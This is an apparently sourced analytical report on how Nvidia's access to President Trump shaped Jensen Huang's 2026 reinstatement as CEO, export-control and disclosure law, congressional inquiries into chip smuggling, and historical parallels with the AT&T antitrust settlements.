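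Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also helped persuade the directors. Bessent had called for a "dramatic shake-up" at Nvidia the week before. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* describes a weekend of strategising by administration officials.

Accounts differ on who telephoned the board. Mollman reports in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that, according to Semafor's source, Trump himself dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang. Trump would not confirm this. He told CNBC, "Basically, I was represented at the board," but said in the same interview that he had spoken to the directors and convinced them.

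Huang gave sworn testimony to House investigators on 1 December. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who took part in the questioning, said Huang had told them it was Vance who called the board and urged the directors to reinstate him. When *Huang told lawmakers Vance urged Nvidia board to reinstate him* (Lotz, 2026) reported this, neither the White House nor Vance's office had responded. Khanna is a political opponent of Vance, but his version agrees with what unnamed officials had told reporters a week earlier. Trump could have called the board as well, so Semafor's report may also be right.

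Huang also testified about his usual dealings with Trump, saying "Whenever he calls I'm at his service" and calling it an honour and a duty to help the President succeed. He generally took Trump's calls somewhere private. He told the investigators that he routinely removed messages from his phone, but could not recall whether he had deleted any exchanged with Trump or Lutnick. *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026) takes these details from the transcript.

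Huang said he had spoken with Trump a handful of times over a year. Lutnick had said that Huang and Trump discussed the H200 alone more than a dozen times. Huang and Lutnick may have been describing different periods, or one of them may have been imprecise. Investigators cannot easily find out which figure is closer because there are few written records.

### The board's decision

The directors voted unanimously on Monday 23 November to reinstate Huang. Their chairman, Harvey Jones, said the decision was in the best interests of the company's stockholders, employees, partners and customers. Nvidia added that it had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and was therefore confident that Huang posed no national security risk. According to CNA, the news surprised even the company's most senior executives.

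Trump said that day, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). He praised the directors for not fighting him and said that a different board might have fought him.

The evidence of influence here is stronger than for almost any of the companies' own successes in Washington. The board had refused Huang's offer to return only days earlier, then reversed its decision after the President pressed it to, and cited the government in its explanation. The directors may have had other reasons, since Nvidia's shares were falling and they have a duty to shareholders. Trump said that the fall in AI shares had helped him make his case. But only the government could have given the directors the assurance about national security.

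That assurance is hard to evaluate because it came from an administration that was campaigning for Huang's return. Trump said the attorney general had told him that officials had found no sign of Huang breaking the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). This may well be true, and a Justice Department official repeated it a week later. But the department was still conducting a criminal investigation connected with Megaspeed, and Nvidia's board accepted the government's answer before a committee of its own directors had finished examining whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang.

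### Was Trump protecting the economy?

The simplest explanation is that Trump was afraid of a crash. The biggest technology companies have spent about $800 billion this year on data centres and their equipment, and many households have been spending more because their shares have gone up. Some economists worried that growth would slow if share prices kept falling. On 3 December, while Huang was testifying to the Senate, Trump wrote that he did not want to preside over "a Financial Collapse" and end up like Herbert Hoover, who was president when the Great Depression began. Spiering (2026) writes in *Trump's Big Bet on Jensen Huang* that Trump now wants credit for a bailout that cost taxpayers nothing.

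Nvidia's shares rose 33 per cent on the day of the reinstatement, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO amid pressure from Trump, investors* (2026). A rise of that size reverses a 25 per cent fall. The S&P 500 rose 4.7 per cent, but much of that came from Nvidia itself. If Nvidia made up 7 per cent of the index beforehand, its rise would account for about 2.3 of the 4.7 percentage points.

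Trump's statements about the market are not quite consistent. When CNBC asked whether the previous week's fall in technology shares had affected his thinking, he answered "Probably so", but said that the long term had mattered more. *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026) transcribes much of the interview. However, he told *The New York Times* that he "just thought [Huang] should be running the company" and had not known that the news would have such an effect. He may have been worried about the market without expecting one appointment to lift it so much. The timing supports the view that the market influenced him, since his demands grew firmer as share prices fell, and he told CNBC that he had felt "more strongly" as he watched what was happening to the company.

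If Trump intervened mainly because he feared a crash, this is a clear case of structural power. Nvidia's board had not asked for his help and had turned Huang down, but Trump intervened anyway because so much of the economy depended on the company.

### Loyalty, or money?

Trump also liked Huang and thought the board had treated him unfairly. Madhani and Rugaber write that Trump, whose own infidelity the press had covered, "bristled" at the idea of a man losing the company he had built because of affairs. Trump and Huang first met in January 2025, when Huang came to the White House soon after DeepSeek's chatbot alarmed the industry. People familiar with that meeting told Spiering that Huang and Sacks were among the first technology leaders to offer Trump a plan for competing with China.

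Critics on the left suspect self-interest. Common Dreams' *Crony Capitalism's Battle Cry* (2026) argues that Trump will accept such conduct if big companies and share prices benefit and he "makes a bundle". Trump owns Nvidia shares, though the White House says outside institutions manage them without his involvement, and Nvidia had given money for his ballroom. These facts give him a possible motive but are weak evidence that he acted on it. A president without Nvidia shares would also have wanted to stop a fall in the market, and his officials would still have had to answer the board's questions about security.

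Loyalty probably explains some things that the economic argument doesn't. Trump could have calmed investors by expressing confidence in Kress, the interim chief executive, or by urging the board to choose a permanent successor quickly. Apparently he wanted Huang in particular. He also defended Huang in personal terms, saying that Huang had apologised to his family and "learned a big lesson". No president campaigned to reinstate Intel's chief executive Brian Krzanich when he lost his job in 2018 over a relationship with an employee.

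### Was Huang's absence a threat to national security?

Trump's third reason was that a Chinese company might hire Huang. He told CNBC that losing the "brain power" of someone like Huang would be a far bigger threat than anything reporters were asking him about. When the interviewer raised reports that Alice Huang had been in contact with a Chinese intelligence officer, Trump said, "Well, who isn't in contact?" He said that he himself had just seen Xi and that they had talked about Huang at length.

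Trump did not name any Chinese company that had approached Huang, though Huang's knowledge of Nvidia's plans would certainly help China. Moving there would have been an extraordinary step for an American billionaire with most of his fortune in Nvidia shares, and since 2022 US rules have forbidden Americans to help China's advanced chip factories without a licence. The more immediate danger was that a foreign intelligence service had already got close to Huang, and officials had not finished investigating it.

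Trump had treated Tan's connections to China very differently. Tan had invested in Chinese companies, mostly openly, and Trump told him to resign. Yet Trump told Huang's company to take him back even though US officials suspected that Huang had been involved with a Chinese agent. Both decisions could be defended on the grounds that Huang is much more valuable than Tan, so the country should accept a greater risk to keep him. If that was Trump's reasoning, he weighed Huang's commercial success against the security risk. It also mattered that Tan had no relationship with Trump when the accusations came out, whereas Huang had spent almost two years building one. Trump stopped calling for Tan to resign after the two met.

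Some of the strongest objections came from conservatives. In *The Limits of the Great Man Theory of Business*, Rothman (2026) argues that a genius for business does not exempt anyone from accountability, especially when national security is involved. He adds that Trump has weakened the authority of Nvidia's board to manage risk, and that Republicans may now have to answer for whatever the investigations find at the company. His point about the board applies even if Huang did nothing illegal, because directors must be able to remove a chief executive whose judgement they no longer trust. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, promised to investigate anyone "selling out our national security for financial gain".

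### Is Huang indispensable?

Most of Trump's reasons depend on the belief that nobody could replace Huang. "We have to protect our geniuses," he told CNBC, and he said Huang had chips in his brain that nobody else knew about. *Chipping away at the myth of the indispensable company* (Sonnenfeld and Henriques, 2026) argues that no executive is indispensable and that Nvidia is becoming less so, because more and more American competitors are designing chips for training and running AI models.

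Sonnenfeld and Henriques also think Washington misread the fall in share prices. AI shares had been unstable for weeks before Huang resigned, and the two writers say investors were worried less about chips than about Nvidia's finances. The company had increased its stakes in other companies from about $7 billion to $99 billion. It had also conditionally guaranteed up to $105 billion in leases for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, and backed as much as $125 billion of a financing programme with Wall Street firms. Together these guarantees could reach $230 billion, about six months of Nvidia's revenue. Many of the companies Nvidia supports are also its customers, so a fall in demand for AI could both reduce its sales and cause losses on its investments and guarantees.

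This is a good argument against the idea that everything depends on one man, but it makes the company look more important. If Nvidia has promised to cover its customers' debts, its failure would damage much of the AI industry whoever was in charge. Competitors may eventually supply the chips, but they would not take over its guarantees.

The share price cannot show how much of the 33 per cent rise came from Huang's talent, because investors learned several things at once that Monday. Huang was back, the uncertainty about who would lead Nvidia was over, the government had said it had no evidence against him, and the President had shown he would intervene to help the company. Investors evidently thought Nvidia was worth far more with Huang than without him, but the rise is weaker evidence against Sonnenfeld and Henriques than it seems.

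Huang's eleven days away also didn't test whether Nvidia could manage without him, because its current chips were already in production and it had announced their successors long before. A chief executive's absence might affect the designs that come out several years later. Huang co-founded Nvidia and has led it for more than thirty years, so he may be unusually hard to replace. But the company employs thousands of engineers, and if important designs existed only in his head, the board would have had good reason to get them written down.

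### Does access protect a company?

| Company | What the government wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, August 2025 | Tan's resignation | Tan stayed, and the government took 9.9 per cent |
| Nvidia, August 2025 | A share of its China revenue | Nvidia agreed, after bargaining |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | Any lawful military use of Claude | Anthropic refused, was labelled a risk and sued |
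| AI developers, June 2026 | A "partnership" with the public | Trump raised the idea, to the surprise of some companies |
| Nvidia, November 2026 | Huang's return | The board agreed |

The government can make these demands because it controls things the companies need. It can hold back a grant or an export licence, cancel a contract, or publicly call a company a danger to the country. In Huang's case, it could offer an assurance that the board could not get elsewhere. The companies can offer money, shares, investment in America and public praise. They can also refuse to supply something the government wants, as Anthropic did, though few companies would risk it when one customer has so much power over their other customers.

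Nvidia's access to Trump did not spare it from demands. Huang was one of the executives closest to him, but Trump still asked for part of the company's China revenue. Huang also testified that someone at the White House, though not Trump, had asked Nvidia to contribute to the ballroom. A company whose leader sees the President often may receive more requests, because the President knows what it can afford and it has more goodwill to lose by refusing. But Anthropic and Intel had little access when their troubles began, and the government demanded more of them. Being close to Trump seems to get a company better terms and a chance to argue its case before he decides.

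Brown and Huang's study of the Obama years suggests that the protection also lasts only as long as the President's power. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and several of them already see Nvidia as Trump's company. Trump's support has not stopped the Securities and Exchange Commission from investigating whether Nvidia misled its investors, or members of both parties from asking Jensen Huang, its chief executive, hostile questions.

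In November, Huang's access to the President protected him rather than Nvidia. The board, which is legally responsible for the company, had decided Nvidia was better off without him, but he got his job back with help from the President, who said he knew perhaps one of the directors. The shareholders gained a great deal that day, so the board may have been wrong to remove him. But if the investigations go badly, the directors will have to decide again whether Huang should stay, and this time they will know the President may object.

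## What limits do law and Congress set?

No American law stops a chief executive from calling the President about company business. Congress could hardly pass one, because the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government. But Congress can require companies to disclose their lobbying, restrict what officials may own, and decide which exports to allow.

### What a caller has to disclose

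Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a conversation with the President about federal policy counts as a lobbying contact, just like a conversation with a senator. But a company need not name an employee as a lobbyist if he makes only one such contact or spends less than a fifth of his working time on lobbying over three months. For a chief executive who works 60 hours a week, a fifth of three months' work is 156 hours. If he spoke to the President for half an hour every week and prepared for five hours each time, he would spend only about 72 hours on lobbying.

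Huang told House investigators that Trump and Lutnick were his two main contacts in the administration, and that he met Lutnick about as rarely as he spoke to Trump. Even if he spent enough time on lobbying to qualify as a lobbyist, Nvidia would only have to report his name, the offices its lobbyists contacted and the issues they raised, not whom he spoke to, when, or what he asked for.

White House visitor logs would fill part of this gap. The Secret Service records who enters the building, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that the Freedom of Information Act does not give the public a right to records of visits to the President's office. Obama and Biden chose to release most of their logs, but Trump does not release his. The logs also do not cover calls, and Huang testified that he and Trump generally spoke by phone.

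The Presidential Records Act of 1978 requires the White House to keep records of official business, but the public can't request them until five years after a president leaves office, which for Trump would be 2034. The law does not apply to Huang, who was free to delete his own messages unless an investigation required him to keep them. He said he rarely exchanged texts with Trump and never emailed him. According to Mollman, other Nvidia employees usually attended Huang's in-person meetings with Trump and Lutnick but did not usually listen to his calls with the President. Nvidia may therefore have no record of what Huang told Trump.

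### The President's Nvidia shares

David Sacks needed waivers from section 208 of the federal criminal code, a conflict-of-interest law. It counts the finances of an official's spouse and children under 18 as well as his own. A Commerce Department official who owned more than $15,000 of Nvidia shares could not ordinarily handle one of the company's licences without a waiver. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years if the official broke the law wilfully.

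The conflict-of-interest law does not apply to the President or the Vice President. The Justice Department concluded in 1974 that it was not meant to cover them, and Congress wrote the exemption into law in 1989. The argument for the exemption is that someone else can do a disqualified official's work, but nobody else can exercise the President's powers. That is a good reason to let a president make export decisions, but a much weaker reason to let him own shares in the exporter, since he could sell them without giving up any of his duties. The Senate made Wilson sell his General Motors shares before it would confirm him, but it has no such power over a president.

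A president must disclose his investments once a year and report most share trades within 45 days. Trump's filings show his accounts bought up to $1 million of Nvidia shares on 6 January 2026, according to YAC News' *Trump approved Nvidia China chip sales after intelligence warning* (2026). A week later, his administration published the rule that opened the way for H200 licences. Trump's representatives said independent managers with sole authority over trading had made the purchases.

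YAC News, an advocacy site, acknowledges that the filings do not show any agreement connecting the shares to the policy. The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Trump had announced the H200 decision on 8 December and anyone buying shares in January could already have known about it. Nvidia was also the most valuable company in the world, so a manager with no inside knowledge might well have bought its shares.

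The independent management of Trump's accounts rebuts the charge that he traded on secret information, but he still has a conflict of interest because he can look at his own filings. An official with a blind trust does not know what it holds. If Trump's accounts still held $1 million of Nvidia shares in November, they gained about $330,000 on the day the board reinstated Huang. That is a small sum for Trump and probably mattered less to him than the fall in the whole market, but it would have been more than enough to disqualify a Commerce official.

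*Jensen Huang faces Congress behind closed doors and under oath* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions a *New York Times* finding of a dozen ties between the Trump family and Nvidia. Even if Section 208 applied to the President, it would not cover investments that belonged only to his adult children. Critics have also questioned Lutnick's close relationship with Huang, but a friendship would not break this law unless Lutnick also had money at stake.

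Bribery law is stricter but harder to apply. Prosecutors must prove that an official accepted something of value in return for an official act, and the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity limits the evidence they can use against a president. Huang confirmed to the Senate that Nvidia gave $25 million for the White House ballroom, about five times what it spent on lobbying in 2025. The company says the gift had nothing to do with its business interests. Nobody has produced evidence of a bargain, which would be needed to prove otherwise.

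### Can the government charge for permission to export?

Two laws conflict with the revenue shares that Trump negotiated with Huang. The Constitution says that Congress may not tax "Articles exported from any State", and the Supreme Court has read this strictly. In 1998 it struck down a harbour charge on exports because the charge depended on the cargo's value, not on use of the harbour. A fee of 15 per cent of sales has the same defect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also forbids the government to charge a fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application.

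When Trump announced the 15 per cent share for the H20 in August 2025, his press secretary said that the Commerce Department was still working out whether and how it could be done legally. Nvidia could not sell the chip without a licence, and Trump had described the payment as something he wanted in return for a "release", so the payment was not a gift. This weakens the best defence of the arrangement, which was that the money was neither a tax nor a fee because Nvidia had agreed to pay it.

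A second defence was that a chip shipped straight from Taiwan to China, without entering the United States, is arguably not exported "from any State". This might answer the constitutional objection, but it does not address the ban on licence fees.

The import tariff on H200s passing through the United States relies on a 1962 law that lets the President restrict imports for national security. This is a stronger position, because the law gives the President wide discretion and a tariff is not formally a licence fee. However, routing the chips through the United States makes them exports from a state, which they might not have been before. Customs law also normally refunds most of the duty on re-exported goods. A court might therefore decide that a tariff on chips that enter the country only to leave it is really a tax on exports.

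This question may never reach a court. Nvidia and AMD, which pay the money, could sue but would risk losing the licences. Judges usually dismiss cases brought by people who object to a policy but have not suffered a particular loss from it. The arrangement could therefore last for years even if it is illegal.

Officials are supposed to refuse an export licence if the sale would endanger national security, and a payment does not make a dangerous chip safer. But if the H200 is safe to sell, the government has no security reason to charge for the licence.

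### The chip bills

Congress can avoid these questions by writing the export rules itself, as it did with satellites in 1998. It has come close several times since 2025, each time by trying to add chip measures to the defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century.

The first attempt was the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer their most advanced products to American buyers before selling them to China. Microsoft, a large Nvidia customer, supported it. Huang argued that it would hurt the United States, and the White House also opposed it. The Senate included it in its version of the defence bill in October 2025, but congressional leaders left it out of the final bill in December, the month Trump allowed the H200 sales. Nvidia had lobbied hard against the act, but the leaders may have dropped it simply because they did not want to send a Republican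 president a defence bill with a measure he disliked.

Supporters of tighter controls tried again in 2026 with three bills:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some means of checking whether anyone had illegally diverted them.
- The MATCH Act concerns the equipment that factories use to make chips.

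Republican senator Jim Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Beijing objected that the measures threatened global supply chains, Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

Tim Scott first supported the bills on 3 December, the day Huang testified to Scott's committee, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last one needed to attach them to the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Both chambers still have to pass the final bill, and Trump could veto it, though Congress overrode his veto of a defence bill in January 2021.

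The Blackwell ban would not change what Nvidia can sell today, because Trump already refuses to allow sales of the chips to China. Trump says he would allow them in "two or three years", but the ban would expire before then, in mid-2028, unless Congress extended it. While the ban lasted, the President could not approve Blackwell sales to China, so Huang could not get them approved by persuading him. The H200 would still need individual licences, so officials would keep their discretion over the chip that Nvidia has been allowed to sell.

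The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be software that reports a chip's location or a periodic inspection of the buyer's premises. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, points out that a buyer who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. This criticism is fair, and the Commerce Department could address it by choosing location checks or surprise inspections. The law's effect would therefore depend a good deal on the Commerce Department, whose enforcement Congress is now investigating.

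The chip industry has opposed the bill. According to Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review* reported that Nvidia had privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible. If so, Foster learned something from the company that he would not have learned from the industry's public campaign. Nvidia could have told him this and opposed the bill without contradicting itself, because a feasible requirement can still be too expensive or put off customers.

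### Megaspeed and the Commerce Department

Congress is also investigating how Nvidia and the government have applied the existing rules. The inquiries centre on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company that became a major Nvidia customer. In 2024 the Commerce Department began examining whether Megaspeed was sending Nvidia chips to China, and the case later moved to the Justice Department, according to Milwaukee Sun's *US Senate Banking Committee seeks Lutnick, Jensen's testimony*, which relays reports by CBS News and *The New York Times*.

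The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that his department and others had agreed to list Megaspeed but that Commerce "has the pen". CBS reported that Commerce had added no companies to the list since October 2025. It later reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and a senior official had repeatedly blocked scrutiny of companies suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Lutnick called that report "fake news".

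Lutnick's friendship with Huang could explain the lack of new listings, and so could the trade truce with China. The truce fits the dates better, since Trump met Xi at the end of October 2025, and it would also explain why the department stopped listing companies that had nothing to do with Nvidia.

### What Huang denied

The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House Select Committee on China questioned Huang under oath for nearly 12 hours on 1 December. He answered "I do not recall" 138 times, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). Two days later he was the only witness at the Senate Banking Committee's public hearing.

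Huang's denials about smuggling concerned what he knew or believed, so they could all be true even if Megaspeed did divert chips to China. He told the House that Megaspeed had not done so "to the best of my knowledge". In his written statement to the Senate, he said he believed Nvidia had never knowingly supplied restricted chips to a buyer who was passing them on to China or planned to. When Warren accused him of lying when he said earlier that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion, he replied, "It was not a lie."

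He gave firmer answers about his contacts with China. He acknowledged that he dealt directly with senior Chinese officials but denied that they had asked him to oppose export controls or to lobby Trump for H200 or Blackwell sales. Asked whether Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, had made such requests, he answered, "Absolutely not, sir." He also denied telling her about his conversations with Trump, and said the government had never given him an intelligence briefing about her.

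Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness" (Curi, *Willful blindness*, 2026). The phrase has legal weight because the export regulations can treat a seller as knowing about a diversion if he deliberately avoided finding out. But Mast was giving a politician's opinion after an interview, and a court would need evidence that Huang had suspected something and chosen not to look. A Justice Department official said on 30 November that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The department has subpoenaed the company in smuggling cases as a witness, not as the focus of the investigation (EconoTimes, *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

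Testimony from Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, made Huang's account harder to assess. Asked whether Huang might have wanted him to contact the government about Megaspeed as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter said one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. His answer shows doubt but is not evidence of a favour, and the committee's Republican majority selected the excerpt.

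Nvidia's witnesses also left it unclear when the company stopped supplying Megaspeed. At the Senate hearing, Mike Rounds asked Huang about a decision to stop sales in June 2025. Huang did not dispute the date, according to Mollman, and explained that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let inspectors look at some of the boxes in its data centres. Teter testified that he had ordered a block on sales in October 2025. Nvidia may have stopped its own sales in June and imposed a formal ban in October. Any chips that arrived between those dates would have reached a customer Nvidia already distrusted.

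Huang had named Teter as the person responsible for Nvidia's compliance with the export rules, but Teter said "it really wasn't him", according to Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, quoted in *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026). Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had since created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee to oversee national security and export controls.

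### Can Congress find out what was said?

Of all these checks, only the congressional interviews have produced evidence about private conversations between Huang and Trump. Lawmakers learned from sworn testimony how often the two men spoke, that Huang usually took the calls alone, and that the White House had asked Nvidia for money for the ballroom. None of this would have appeared on a disclosure form. But Huang appeared before them only after a suspected intelligence operation and a public scandal, almost a year after the H200 decision.

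Lawmakers also depend on what the people involved remember and are willing to say. Scott has told Nvidia to preserve its documents, which may protect any messages Huang has not already deleted. Meeks, an opponent of the administration, said Huang had received guidance from the White House about his testimony. Witnesses often prepare with others, but such contact makes it harder to treat Huang as an independent source on what the White House did.

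Lutnick may know more about how conversations with Trump led to licences. The Senate Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for him by voice vote on 3 December, after he postponed an earlier appearance. *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026) reports that Scott can issue it only if Lutnick fails to testify on 17 December. Senators want to ask him about a classified memo that reportedly warned him about Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. Even under subpoena, Lutnick could refuse to describe conversations with the President by claiming executive privilege, which protects some confidential advice to a president. A court fight over that claim could take years.

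From January, Democrats will control the committees and can issue subpoenas without Republican support. Meeks is in line to lead the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Scott and Warren have said they are open to calling Nvidia's whole board to testify. The directors could describe what Vance and other officials told them in November. They cannot claim executive privilege themselves, but the White House might try to assert it over those conversations.

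Congress could also require companies to report the date and subject of every contact, however brief, between their chief executives and the President. The Supreme Court upheld compulsory disclosure by lobbyists in 1954, so such a rule might well survive a legal challenge if it applied only to the companies. Under this rule, the public would have learned in December 2025, while Congress was still deciding what to put in the defence bill, that Huang had discussed the H200 with Trump more than a dozen times, if that number is right.

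## When did earlier technology policy equate company and nation?

The Tunney Act of 1974 requires a company that settles an antitrust suit with the government to disclose what its people said or wrote to any federal official about the settlement. Only contacts between its lawyers in the case and the Justice Department's lawyers are exempt. Congress passed the law partly because of how the telephone company AT&T had settled a suit in 1956, with help from the Defense Department under Charles Wilson.

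AT&T told the government that the country needed the company as it was. Chip, computer and satellite makers later made similar arguments.

| Companies | What they asked for | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1952 to 1956 | To keep its equipment maker | Granted |
| AT&T, 1981 | To stay in one piece | Refused |
| Chip makers, 1985 to 1987 | Protection from Japan, and research money | Granted |
| Computer makers, 1993 to 1996 | Looser export controls | Granted, then partly reversed |
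| Satellite makers, 1995 to 1996 | Export licences from the Commerce Department | Granted, then reversed |

### The suit against AT&T

AT&T was the parent company of the Bell System, which ran most of the country's telephones. Its local companies connected homes and offices, its Long Lines division carried calls between cities, Western Electric made the equipment, and Bell Laboratories did the research. AT&T considered itself a natural monopoly, a business with such high costs that one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"* explains that AT&T also overcharged for long-distance and business calls to keep household and rural service cheap. A competitor could take the profitable calls and leave AT&T unable to pay for the rest. By this reasoning, anything that weakened the company would also hurt its customers.

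The Justice Department sued AT&T in January 1949. State regulators had complained that they could not tell whether the prices charged by Western Electric, AT&T's equipment subsidiary, were reasonable, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Antitrust Reform Act of 1992* (1992). Those prices affected telephone bills because regulators let each local company earn a fair return on its investment. If a local company paid Western Electric $120,000 for a switchboard that would have cost $100,000 in a competitive market, and regulators allowed a return of 6 per cent, its customers would pay $7,200 a year towards that return instead of $6,000. AT&T would also keep the extra $20,000 through its ownership of Western Electric. The department asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T, split Western Electric into three competing companies and make AT&T buy its equipment by competitive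 bidding.

AT&T had a reasonable defence. California's regulator had just found that Western Electric charged 45 per cent less than the average independent manufacturer, according to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit*. But the independents could sell almost nothing to the Bell companies, by far the largest customers, so they produced less and probably had higher costs. Nobody knew what Western Electric would have charged with a competitor of its own size.

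Four months after the government sued AT&T, Truman (1949) wrote to the company's president, Leroy Wilson, that he hoped Bell Laboratories would take over the Sandia laboratory, part of the atomic weapons programme, as a service "in the national interest". AT&T took on the work and could then argue that the country's defence depended on the company. This was partly true, because the government had chosen to rely on it.

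AT&T used this argument in 1952, during the Korean War, when it asked the Attorney General to postpone the case so that Bell Laboratories' staff could continue their defence work. Defense Secretary Robert Lovett supported the request, relying on a memo from AT&T's lawyers without checking whether the trial would need those staff. The Attorney General refused, saying a delay would mean "a rather permanent abandonment" of the government's efforts.

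### Wilson's letter and Brownell's tip

AT&T did better after Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953. His Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, announced that he was reviewing the antitrust cases he had inherited. In June he met AT&T's general counsel, T. Brooke Price, at the Greenbrier, a resort in West Virginia. Brownell told him "that a way ought to be found to get rid of the case", according to the House Judiciary Committee. He suggested that AT&T look for practices it could give up without really hurting its business, and said he could get the President's approval in five minutes. Price later called this "a little friendly tip", according to *Company Replies* (Shanahan, 1974).

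Soon afterwards Charles Wilson, now Defense Secretary, sent Brownell a letter urging him to settle the case and leave Western Electric with AT&T, "in the interests of national defense". Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Laboratories, had supplied the text. Kelly had just spent five months as an unpaid consultant at the Pentagon while Bell Laboratories continued to pay him.

Wilson had to sell his General Motors shares, but that did not stop him from presenting AT&T's argument as the Pentagon's. He may well have agreed with it, since AT&T did important defence work. But Brownell could not tell from the letter whether anyone at the Pentagon had examined the question independently.

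The letter gave Brownell a respectable reason to settle, but it probably did not change his mind, because he had already told Price that he wanted to. But Stanley Barnes, the head of his antitrust division, was still pressing for the separation of Western Electric in November 1954. Price visited the Pentagon's new general counsel that month, who promptly wrote to Barnes in support of AT&T.

Brownell then put Edward Foote, a lawyer with little antitrust experience, in charge of the settlement talks. Foote invited Price to dinner at his home and told him it would be "silly to consider trying" the case. In 1955, while Foote was preparing advice for Barnes on the possible settlements, AT&T gave him unattributed memos on plain paper. The memos were written as objective assessments of each option, but their conclusions were always the ones AT&T wanted.

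Brownell also had officials ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated telephones, whether regulation could replace a breakup. AT&T contacted every commissioner before the officials arrived. The commission replied that its existing powers could provide "substantial safeguards" against unfair prices. According to History of Computer Communications, the commissioners had cut two paragraphs from the staff's draft. In one, the staff admitted that the commission did not know whether Western Electric's prices were as low as competition would make them. In the other, they wrote that the commission's powers depended on its resources.

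The government and AT&T settled in January 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric but agreed to stay out of every business except regulated communications and to let other companies use its existing patents for free. The two lawyers who had run the government's case refused to sign.

The evidence of AT&T's influence is unusually good because a House committee obtained the company's own documents and published its findings in 1959. The 1992 report that retells the story is not neutral, since it argues for a bill to restrain AT&T's former subsidiaries, and the chairman of the committee that issued it had taken part in the original investigation. Shanahan called the affair one of the few major scandals of Eisenhower's administration but noted that nobody was charged with a crime. It is less certain that AT&T's access decided the outcome. Truman's Attorney General had rejected the same defence argument,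 but Eisenhower's officials were friendlier to business and wanted to clear a backlog of 144 antitrust cases.

### Who gained from the settlement?

AT&T's critics thought the patent licences were worthless because no independent manufacturer could sell telephone equipment to the Bell companies. They were right about telephones, but Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* that 58 per cent of the patents were mainly useful in other industries. Bell Laboratories had worked on many technologies during the war and had invented the transistor and the solar cell.

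The settlement freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all American patents then in force. The researchers counted how often other companies' later patents cited these patents, and compared this with citations of similar patents that did not belong to AT&T. Citations rose by 17 per cent in the first five years. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two thirds of the increase. Nearly all of it came from outside telecommunications, where AT&T still controlled the main customers.

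Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, thought the antitrust suit had allowed the independent American chip industry "to really get started". Some of the credit may belong to AT&T, which had already licensed the transistor fairly freely, though while the government was suing it. Citations are also an imperfect measure of innovation, since inventors may cite patents they learned little from.

The country therefore gained most from the part of the settlement that took something away from AT&T. The researchers found little increase in innovation where AT&T got its way and kept Western Electric.

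### The Pentagon tries again in 1981

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in November 1974. Other companies were now making telephones and selling long-distance calls, and they complained that AT&T would not connect them to its local networks on fair terms. The trial began in January 1981, five days before Ronald Reagan became president.

AT&T again had powerful supporters in the government. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger opposed the suit. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige thought Congress should settle the matter, and his officials believed the country needed an undivided AT&T to compete with Japan. A task force from several departments, excluding Justice, formally recommended that Reagan drop the case.

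A Defense Department study concluded that breaking up AT&T would substantially harm national security. AT&T's lawyers offered the study as evidence, so the judge, Harold Greene, held a hearing on how the department had written it. In *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co*, Greene (1981) found that the department had relied almost entirely on AT&T for the technical parts. Nobody at the agency responsible seemed able to check them. AT&T was the only company that got to comment on the draft, and it received the finished study about a week before the Justice Department did.

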